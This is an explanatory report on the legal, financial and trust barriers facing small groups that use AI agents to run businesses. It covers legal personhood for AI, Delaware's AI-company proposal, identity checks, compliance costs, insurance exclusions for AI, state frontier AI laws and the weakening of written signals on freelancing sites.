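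A group can raise a lot of money quickly and still fail to buy the asset it wants. In November 2021, a group of strangers called ConstitutionDAO raised about $47 million in cryptocurrency from more than 17,000 people within a week to buy an early printed copy of the US Constitution at auction. Kenneth Griffin, a hedge fund manager, bought it for $43.2 million. The group had to keep back some of its money to insure, store and move the document, and anyone could see its total online, so a rival bidder knew roughly how high it could bid. A group that raised money publicly to buy another scarce asset, such as a quay, would have the same problem.

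## Laws and court cases: legal personhood, licenses and bank accounts

Before a group can spend the money it has raised, someone must legally own that money. Most groups form a company to hold it, because a company has legal personhood and its debts are normally separate from its owners' debts.

AI agents lack legal personhood, and the law generally treats them as tools of the people who use them. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. But Andon Labs, the startup behind the experiment, signed the three-year lease (blooloop, *Andon Market*) and formally employs the shop's two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026). If the shop fell behind on its rent, the landlord would have to pursue Andon Labs.

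This is not much of a handicap for a small group, which has people who can own assets and sign documents. It is harder to get other people to approve what the company wants to do next.

### Five steps to lending money

Suppose two people in California want to lend money to many households, with AI agents assessing applicants and keeping the accounts. They need the following.

| Step | What AI can do | Who decides | Usual time |
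|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Draft the documents | State registry | Same day to a few weeks |
| Federal tax number | Prepare the form | Internal Revenue Service | Minutes online |
| Bank account | Compare banks, assemble the documents | The bank | Days to weeks |
| Payment processing | Connect the software, describe the business | Payment company and its bank | Days to weeks |
| Lending license | Draft the application and the lending policies | State regulator | Months |

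Incorporation is easy because the registry mostly checks whether the form is complete. Even so, Government Technology reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably couldn't start a limited liability company (LLC) by itself because of the "human touches" in the process. To get a tax number, nearly every company must also name a living person as its "responsible party", and the Internal Revenue Service gives each such person only one number a day. One person would need almost three years to get numbers for a thousand companies.

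The bank is the first party free to refuse the company. It can turn away a customer it considers risky or unprofitable, and a new lender may well be both. Stripe Atlas gets ordinary startups an account within two business days, but a lender is a more complicated customer than a software company. Payment companies often restrict lending businesses too, and may ask to see the license first.

California requires these lenders to have a net worth of at least $25,000 and a bond of the same size, and it checks the backgrounds of the people in charge. Once the application is complete, the regulator has 60 days to decide. It must grant the license unless it has specific grounds to refuse, such as a false statement or a recent crime of dishonesty. AI therefore helps mainly by completing the application sooner. If the paperwork would have taken three weeks, doing it instantly would shorten the whole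 process by about a quarter.

That one license would let the two founders lend in a state of about 39 million people, if investors supplied the money and the business could afford the ongoing cost of compliance. Most other states would require their own license for consumer loans, and the founders would need a banking license to fund the loans with deposits.

AI cannot hold some other licenses at all. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware law in force since April 2026 bars nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses or physicians. A clinic with excellent diagnostic software therefore still needs a licensed doctor.

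### Who has to prove their identity

Banks and payment firms must verify a client's identity before serving them, a process called a know-your-customer check. For a company, they must identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. American banks normally have to identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five founders held 20% each, the bank wouldn't have to identify any of them as an owner, but it would still have to identify one of them as the person in control. An AI agent can't be that person, no matter how much of the business it runs.

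Company registries vary much more. In 2021 the US Congress passed a law requiring most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. An American founder can therefore register a company without the government checking who owns it, and first has to prove ownership at the bank.

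Britain, by contrast, has required new company directors and people with significant control of a company to verify their identity with Companies House, the national registry, since November 18, 2025. Existing directors and people with significant control had about a year to do the same, and that period has just ended. EU countries keep registers of beneficial owners, though a 2022 court ruling ended general public access to them. A single EU rulebook on customer checks will apply from July 10, 2027. Until then, the details differ between countries.

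The US Treasury's financial crime unit warned in November 2024 that criminals were using AI-generated documents and video to get past identity checks. This makes the checks less effective against quick fraud, but they are still an obstacle for a group that wants to operate for years, because banks repeat them and the people behind a false identity can go to prison.

### When a bank closes an account

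In early 2024 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee reported that eight large banks had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total. If every business faced that risk every year, 13% would lose an account within five years. But the risk is surely uneven. Some of the closed accounts were dormant, and a new lender probably faces a higher risk than a bakery.

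A customer's options when a bank closes or refuses an account depend on the country. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, British banks must usually give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account, and small businesses can complain to an ombudsman. EU law gives consumers, but not companies, a right to a basic account. France extends that right to companies, and a company that has been refused an account can ask the central bank to assign it a bank.

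In the United States, an executive order of August 2025 directed regulators to stop banks from dropping customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, but it gave customers no general right to an account. Banks also cannot legally tell a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious. AI can draft a good complaint in minutes, but the complaint is of limited use to a customer who doesn't know why the bank closed their account.

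### A company with no people in it

Some legal scholars think software could get most of the benefits of personhood without any new law. In the best-known proposal, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern suggests that an LLC with no members (the legal term for its owners) could serve as a legal shell for software. A person would form the company, write an operating agreement requiring it to do whatever the software decides, and then leave, which would give the software control of a legal person without making it one.

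Many LLC laws dissolve a company that has no members, often after 90 days. A later version of the idea avoids this by using two companies. The founder puts both under the software's control, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, although no human owns either.

Critics reply that courts would find some way to stop this. Judges might think it too far outside legal experience, fear machines taking control, or hold that the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects these objections. The argument relies on the flexibility of American LLCs. Organizers can have the company controlled in whatever way they like, as Bayern (2019) explains in a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog.

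Bayern may be right about the statutes, though no court seems to have ruled on such a company. In practice, the company would still need a living person for its tax number and bank account. Without an account, it could sign contracts, but few businesses could pay it. A small group would gain little from such a company anyway, because it already has people who can be members. It would mainly benefit people who want nobody to answer for what the company does.

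### Laws against AI personhood, and two proposals for AI-run companies

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That article listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee among four states that have passed such laws. Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

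Fox News reports that Utah's law stops courts and government bodies from recognizing AI, land, plants or bodies of water as persons. The law doesn't clearly block Bayern's method, in which the legal person is the company. Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming also have special legal forms for organizations that run partly on blockchain software, according to *Legal Personhood*.

Bills in some other states go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It would also bar them from decision-making roles in companies (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The bill's sponsor wants courts to blame the human responsible rather than the AI. A Kentucky proposal would similarly prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*,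 2026). If courts read Ohio's ban broadly, the two lenders might have to approve every loan themselves and so lose much of the advantage of using AI.

Delaware is considering nearly the opposite. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft from the Delaware House of Representatives, would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Each AIC would have exactly one member, who must sign the founding document and keep the company adequately capitalized. In return, the member would not have to pay for the agent's mistakes, except in cases such as fraud, willful lawbreaking or business outside the company's stated purpose.

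The two lenders would first need an ordinary Delaware company, because only an entity can apply to the test program. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would then have 30 days to decide, with possible extensions, and its decision could not be appealed. The committee could exempt the AIC from a state licensing rule only if the agency in charge of that rule agreed, so the state's lending regulator could still block an exemption from its own rules. Each test would have to end within 24 months. The draft excludes banking and bars an AIC from having the word "bank" in its name.

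Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form gives people a defined entity to claim damages from, and that a ban would push autonomous businesses offshore. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework, so he has an interest in its success. On October 26, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn notes that in mid-November the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced.

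Claudio Zucca identifies a problem with capital requirements for such companies in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. If an owner divides $1 million among 20 companies, a customer who loses $400,000 can recover at most $50,000 from the company responsible. Many of these companies may also run on the same model, so a single defect could harm all their customers at once. Delaware's committee could refuse obvious attempts at splitting, but they would be harder to prevent under a permanent law with quick registration.

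In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI agents, with or without human shareholders. Even the most autonomous type would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). It would also need a human compliance officer if money-laundering rules applied to it, as they would to most lenders. A Senate committee was still debating the bill in August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

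The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing the accountable human leaves a gap in liability, since nobody can send an AI to prison. President Javier Milei replies in the Office of the President of Argentina's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that personhood is more useful for riskier firms because it attaches assets to their activities, and victims can claim those assets. This works when the company has enough assets, which Zucca doubts. Milei also expects AI to lower barriers to entry and thinks legal status would help small firms compete. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood altogether and recommend that natural persons stay in control.

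### An online group in court

Courts can treat a group as an entity even if it never registered as one. Ooki DAO, for example, ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is an online group that makes decisions by voting with digital tokens and carries out many of them through software. Its founders first ran the platform through a company, then handed control to the token holders. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform without identity checks.

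Nobody came to court to defend the Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who appeared might have revealed themselves as a member and become personally liable. In June 2023 a federal judge in California ruled against the DAO by default. Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that the judge treated it as an unincorporated association, and that American commodities law applies to associations as well as to individuals and companies. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports that the CFTC called the decision precedent-setting and a wake-up call for anyone hoping to avoid the law by forming a DAO.

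A default judgment is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side, but this one still had serious effects. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports that the DAO had to pay more than $640,000 and stop doing business in the United States, and that American web hosts and domain registrars had to take its site down. The members had the burdens of a legal entity without the limited liability that a $100 registration would have given them. The court could also shut the website without locating any of them, by giving orders to the firms that hosted it.

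### How AI agents pay

Most AI agents pay through accounts that belong to people. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can buy things through any accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). The bank or card company has already checked the user, and it will usually turn to the user if a purchase goes wrong. This suits a small group fairly well if one member has an account and is willing to risk it.

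AI agents can pay without a bank by using stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Software needs only a secret key to hold and send them. Since 2025, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase has let agents attach these payments to ordinary web requests. An agent can therefore buy data or computing time from any seller that accepts stablecoins.

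Landlords, tax offices and most employees want ordinary money, though, and the exchanges that convert stablecoins generally have to check their customers' identity. So for most purposes, stablecoins only postpone the identity check until someone converts them. Issuers can also block payments by freezing tokens. Tether, the largest issuer, had frozen more than $2 billion of its tokens by 2025. An American law that takes effect by January 18, 2027 requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens and to run money-laundering checks. The identity checks at exchanges will matter less if more sellers accept stablecoins and keep them.

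Stablecoins help the two lenders even less. Blockchain lending programs typically require more collateral than they lend, such as $150 in other tokens for a $100 loan, and automatically sell the collateral if its price falls too far. This works without courts or identity checks, but only for borrowers who already have $150. A household with no collateral needs a lender that will trust its promise to repay, and that lender needs a legal person that can sue if the household doesn't pay.

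### How often refusal matters

Statutes and judgments establish who may refuse a group, on what grounds and sometimes how quickly, but they contain almost no information about how often a refusal stops anyone. Approval rates help, but they leave out groups that never applied, and applicants who expect to fail often withdraw before a decision. In the year to March 2024, more than 87% of the crypto firm applications that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority dealt with ended in withdrawal, rejection or refusal, mostly because of weak controls against financial crime. Some of those firms could probably have succeeded with better paperwork, which AI can now supply cheaply, but others may have had a business that was unacceptable however good the paperwork.

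The drop in new American banks since the 2008 financial crisis greatly overstates the effect of license refusals. More than 100 banks opened in a typical year before the crisis, and since 2010 the number has usually been well under 20. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made new banks unprofitable.

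Well-connected founders can also get approval quickly. Erebor, a bank whose founders include the technology billionaire Palmer Luckey, applied for a national charter in June 2025 and had preliminary approval by October. By contrast, Custodia, a crypto bank with a Wyoming charter, applied in October 2020 for an account at the Federal Reserve, which would have let it move dollars without going through another bank. The Federal Reserve rejected the application in January 2023, and in October 2025 an appeals court ruled that the Fed had the right to do so.

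## Cost studies: regulatory compliance and the capacity to bear liability

A group that gets a license must pay every year to keep it. It has to file reports, keep records and answer the regulator's questions, and much of this costs about the same whatever the size of the business. It also has to convince clients, insurers and regulators that it could pay for any harm it causes. AI can probably do much of the paperwork, but it can't supply the money needed to cover compliance costs and liability.

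### Fixed costs

Suppose complying with a rule costs every firm $1 million a year. A firm with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, and a firm with $500 million would spend 0.2%. If AI cut the cost by 60% for both, the shares would fall to 8% and 0.08%, so the small firm would still spend 100 times as large a share of its revenue.

The unchanged ratio makes the improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a firm keeps 15% of its revenue as profit before it pays for compliance. If compliance costs $1 million, it needs about $6.7 million in revenue to break even, so the firm with $5 million in revenue loses money. If compliance costs $400,000, it needs only about $2.7 million, and the same firm makes a profit of $350,000. A newcomer presumably cares more about making a profit than about the share of revenue its rival spends on compliance.

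The 60% is an assumption, because good public measurements of how much compliance work AI has saved are hard to find. The best available guide is labor's share of the cost. In surveys of American firms, labor made up 93.9% of compliance costs in the securities industry and 68.4% in manufacturing. If AI removed 60% of the labor and nothing else, total compliance costs would fall by about 56% in securities and 41% in manufacturing. However, the surveys date from 2006 and 2014, and some of that labor is a person showing an inspector around or signing a report.

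Regulators may also respond by asking for outside confirmation, because a long safety policy is weaker evidence that a firm is careful if any firm can produce one in an afternoon. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a new state law on AI developers that moves from disclosure to third-party checks. That law deals with catastrophic risks, and the falling cost of paperwork may have had nothing to do with it, so it's weak evidence of a general response. But the effect could be large. A compulsory $300,000 outside audit would bring the small firm's costs back up from 8% of revenue to 14%. AI could help the firm prepare, but an outside auditor would still have to do the audit.

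### Which firms pay most

The usual claim is that regulation burdens small firms most. The National Association of Manufacturers (2023), which lobbies for American industry, estimated that federal regulation cost $3.079 trillion in 2022, or 12% of GDP, and concluded that small businesses bear a disproportionate share.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found a different pattern. They calculated the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to compliance. To do this, they scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, combined the scores into one for each occupation, and applied these to survey data on the staff of about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. For example, if a firm spends a tenth of its wages on an occupation whose work is 30% regulatory, that occupation adds three percentage points to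 the firm's compliance share.

On average, firms spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of their wage bill on compliance, depending mainly on whether tax work counts. These wages totaled $239 billion in 2014. The manufacturers' figure is much larger partly because it is meant to cover all the costs of regulation, not just wages. The share of wages spent on compliance rises with a firm's size up to about 500 employees and then falls. In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang estimate that the share is 47% higher for these mid-sized firms than for the smallest firms, and 18% higher than for the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about a quarter higher than that of the smallest.

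Many rules exempt the smallest firms, which would explain the rise, and large firms can give the work to specialists, which would explain the fall. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that regulators' enforcement differs enough by firm size to matter.

This is good evidence about existing firms, but an outsider group has other costs too. The figures leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and building systems to follow them, as well as fees for outside lawyers and accountants. They also can't include firms that regulation prevented from starting.

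Regulatory exemptions may particularly benefit small groups that use AI, because many exemptions depend on the number of employees. American employers with fewer than 50 full-time workers don't have to offer health insurance, and those with fewer than 15 employees fall outside the main federal law on job discrimination. Five people with AI might do as much business as a mid-sized firm and still qualify for both exemptions. Legislators could prevent this by basing exemptions on revenue instead.

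### When rules drive small firms out

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, provides better evidence about newcomers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by about half in the following quarters. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, so the law deterred some apps that people would have wanted. It also made apps less intrusive, which was part of its purpose.

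The law applied to any app offered to people in the EU, so it's hard to find similar apps that it didn't cover for comparison. Other changes in the app market could therefore explain part of the drop.

The effects on established firms were much smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews this research. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Demirer and coauthors found that firms stored 26% less data, but that this raised their production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6%, because data is a small part of those costs. According to the review, the more robust finding is that small firms bore the costs and the resulting concentration helped large ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured concentration among companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and analytics. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer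 of these suppliers, and concentration had risen by 17%. Most of that change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

A third of apps could leave even though costs rose by less than 1% elsewhere, because many apps earn almost nothing. A developer whose app brings in $300 a year won't pay a lawyer $1,000 to keep it on sale. AI can now do much of the legal reading and some of the reprogramming for a few dollars, so a similar law would probably drive out fewer apps today.

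AI helps less when compliance requires equipment. A small tannery with excellent AI, for example, would still need somewhere to send its wastewater. *Who Pays When Shared Infrastructure Fails?*, a September 2026 paper, examines rules that forbid factories in Indian textile and tannery clusters to discharge any liquid waste. Many factories relied on a shared treatment plant. When enforcement tightened, the ones that kept operating had their own treatment equipment. These were generally larger exporters, which could spread the cost of the equipment over more output.

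### Too poor to pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. For example, a firm with $2 million in assets could cause $100 million in harm, perhaps because its software controls equipment in many hospitals. The victims could recover at most 2% of their losses from the firm, however the court rules.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that firms have less reason to be careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a firm with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and could halve that chance by spending $100,000 on testing. The testing would prevent $500,000 of expected harm (0.5% of $100 million), so it is worth doing. But it would save the firm only $10,000 (0.5% of $2 million), so a firm that cares only about money won't do it.

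The legal rule affects how much a firm must have in assets before the testing pays for itself. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, and this firm would need $20 million. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so testing would remove the whole 1% risk of having to pay, and $10 million would be enough. The firm with $2 million would skip the testing under either rule.

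The firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Full coverage at a fair price would cost $1 million a year, half of what it owns, and 98% of that would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear.

Having few assets limits what the firm can lose in court, but it also discourages others from working with it. If the software injures patients, they will probably sue the hospital too, and the hospital can't recover much from a supplier with $2 million. A careful hospital will therefore ask for proof of insurance or choose a richer supplier, even if the small firm's software is better. AI makes this problem more common because five people can now write software that thousands of businesses rely on. In the past, a firm that could do $100 million of damage needed a large staff and usually had assets to match.

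### Required capital and insurance

Governments often respond by requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance. California's $25,000 net worth requirement for consumer lenders is a very mild example. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analyzes both remedies. Without insurance, a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law leads them to buy $500,000 of coverage, a fair premium is $5,000, so they bear more of the cost of their actions.

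Insurance can also make people more careful, but only if the insurer can see how careful they are. If the insurer can see a precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cut the premium by $500, whereas without insurance the precaution would save the person only $100. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the insured person has less reason to take the precaution. Firms that use AI agents might benefit, since they can keep a complete log of what the agents did, but insurers have few past losses on which to base a price.

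Both remedies exclude some people whose work does more good than harm. A startup, for example, may expect profits in three years but be unable to pay a premium this year. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is lower than the full harm. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, instead assumed that people's care affects how bad an accident is rather than how likely it is. They found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity altogether could then be the best policy. A group that runs AI agents can make accidents less likely by testing the agents and less severe by limiting how many customers depend on them, so it might face either policy.

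For a small group, compulsory insurance is usually better than a capital requirement, because the group can rely on the insurer's assets instead of raising its own. If the firm with $2 million had to cover half of its possible harm, it would pay about $500,000 a year plus the insurer's costs, instead of raising another $48 million. A group has this option only if an insurer is willing to sell it a policy.

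### Insurers back away from AI

Insurers in the United States are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published forms for excluding generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 filings of these exclusions with state regulators, of which 2,369 were in force. All but 123 concerned types of coverage that contractors and small businesses commonly carry.

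The broadest form of the exclusion removes coverage for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for one estimate might lose coverage for a later claim on that project, even if people did everything else. The same wording could exclude nearly every claim against a group that uses AI for most of its intellectual work.

An insurer can file an AI exclusion form without adding it to many policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who expects insurers to adopt the exclusions soon but thinks nobody will know how widely until customers renew their policies. Many policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a think tank's warning that this could lead to disputes over claims. A large company can pay a claim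 itself and argue with the insurer afterwards, but a small firm may go bankrupt before the dispute is settled.

When the standard forms began to address cyber risk, customers could already buy separate cyber insurance. According to Rosanes, the ordinary state-regulated market does not yet offer an equivalent for AI. Some specialists do, including the reinsurer Munich Re, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now explicitly include AI in their main business policies. The gap in American coverage therefore looks temporary and should narrow as insurers collect data on losses. Until then, it favors companies rich enough to do without insurance.

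### AI laws that exempt the small

The new state AI safety laws place almost all of their burden on large developers. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California and Illinois use the same thresholds.

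| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

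The reporting deadlines for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois details from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have much lighter duties in New York. Their main duty, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026), is to publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also help fund the office that oversees them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them aren't frontier developers. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law applies to perhaps a dozen companies.

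These laws apply regardless of headcount, so five people with a frontier model and $600 million in revenue would count as a large developer. Not forming a company wouldn't exempt them, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) covers any group of persons acting in concert.

Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* expects the rules to have some effect on exempt firms through customers' checks on suppliers. The exemption may also shrink. California legislators wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further laws. A small group is also still subject to the rules of its own industry, such as lending or medicine.

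### Do large firms want regulation?

Many economists suspect that large firms seek regulation to keep rivals out. George Stigler made the general argument in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large firm can profit from a rule that also imposes costs on it. Suppose a rule costs two firms $1 million each, the smaller one closes, and its $5 million in sales go to the larger one. If the larger firm earns 25% on those sales, it gains $1.25 million, which is $250,000 more than the rule cost it.

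In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy by spreading fear about AI. Anthropic had supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The GDPR studies also give the suspicion some support, since they show that a well-meant rule can increase large firms' market share.

The usual reply is that SB 53 is a strange way to exclude small rivals, because it puts the costs on Anthropic and a few similar companies and exempts startups. The industry was also divided over the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. All four groups have had large technology companies as members or backers. The reply is convincing about the present law but less so about later ones, because a company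 could support a narrow law and expect legislators to extend it to smaller developers.

Large firms can also benefit from regulation they never lobbied for. *Who Pays When Shared Infrastructure Fails?* treats political influence as a possible explanation for the survival of large firms in the Indian clusters, but a weaker one than the fixed cost of treatment equipment. Their survival is therefore poor evidence of lobbying.

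A simpler worry about the AI laws is that large developers will get weak rules for themselves. New York first set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in one quarter, enough to pay the reduced maximum for a first violation about every eight minutes.

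The charge of exclusion is strongest where competitors write or enforce the rules. Practicing dentists held most seats on North Carolina's dental board. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as illegal exclusion, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. Doctors and lawyers also have a large say in who may practice in their fields, so a small group that sells AI medical or legal advice is more likely to face this kind of obstacle than one that builds an AI model.

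## Experiments on trust: reputation and signals when persuasive text is cheap

A client who can legally hire a small group still has to decide whether the group is any good. Clients can rarely check this in advance, so they rely on rough clues. For a long time, one clue was the care that went into a letter or proposal, but AI can now write a careful letter in seconds.

### Why a good letter used to mean something

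The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such clues can work. A costly signal is an action that shows quality because imitating it isn't worthwhile for a low-quality sender. Suppose a careful application takes a strong candidate 1 unit of effort and a weak candidate 3, and being taken for a strong candidate is worth 2 units of effort. The strong candidate gains 1 by writing carefully and the weak one would lose 1, so only strong candidates do it. The employer can then trust a careful application even if its content has little to do with the job.

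If AI cuts both costs to 0.1, everyone applies with care, and the employer can no longer use the signal to tell strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose half the candidates are strong. The employer then gives each candidate even odds of being strong, which is worth 1 to the candidate. After subtracting the cost, every candidate gains 0.9, which is only slightly below the previous gain of 1 for strong candidates but up from 0 for weak ones.

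The signal works only if being believed is worth more than the signal costs strong candidates and less than it costs weak ones. A large enough prize therefore makes the signal fail even without AI. If being believed were worth 5, weak candidates would pay 3 to send the signal. This is presumably one reason port authorities never awarded 30-year contracts on the basis of a well-written letter. Easily produced text probably does more damage to small decisions that a newcomer needs first, such as whether to grant a first meeting or place a trial order.

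### What happened on a freelancing site

Galdin and Silbert examined this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They used about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out midway through this period, and in April 2023 the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals.

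An AI model scored the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker got zero on them. The site's click records showed how long each worker had spent. The average before ChatGPT was about a minute and a half, so employers could learn something from even a small effort.

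Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price. By the spring and summer of 2024, this value had dropped to $15, while the value of a one-standard-deviation higher reputation score had risen from $28 to $46. Tailoring had also predicted which hired workers would finish the job with a five-star rating, but it no longer did. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took less time scored higher on tailoring.

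These comparisons don't show who lost work because of the change, since AI also affected the jobs themselves. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they do worse when employers choose mainly on price. The characteristics employers can still see, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

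Employers in the simulation lose little because they pay lower wages for the weaker workers, and the market's total surplus falls by only 1%. The simulation removes the signal completely, but real employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight, so the actual change in hiring by then may have been smaller.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Cui, Dias and Ye, examined the same site and also found that employers gave less weight to cover letters and more to past work on the platform. It found no effect on overall matching rates or wages. Both results can hold if employers make about as many hires as before but choose different people. The study covered only six months, and Cui, Dias and Ye warn that the loss could be worse in markets without a comparable record of past work.

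Science has had similar trouble. In 2025 Kusumegi and colleagues reported that more complex writing used to go with better papers, but that this relationship reversed among papers written with AI. The same year, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap reduces the number of applications reviewers have to read, but doesn't help them judge which are good.

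### What evaluators can use instead

Employers on the freelancing site turned to track records, which puts applicants without one at a disadvantage. The share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71% to 84% after ChatGPT's release.

A group without a track record can rely on referrals, because the person who vouches for it risks their own reputation. This favors people with connections, though a small group may need only one member who has them.

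Live tests are the best alternative for a capable newcomer. A software group can let a client try the product, or run the client's own tests on it, so the client doesn't need to care how old the group is. It also matters little that AI did most of the work, since the group will still have the AI after it wins the contract. But a test has to resemble the job, so five people with no port to run can't show that they would run one well.

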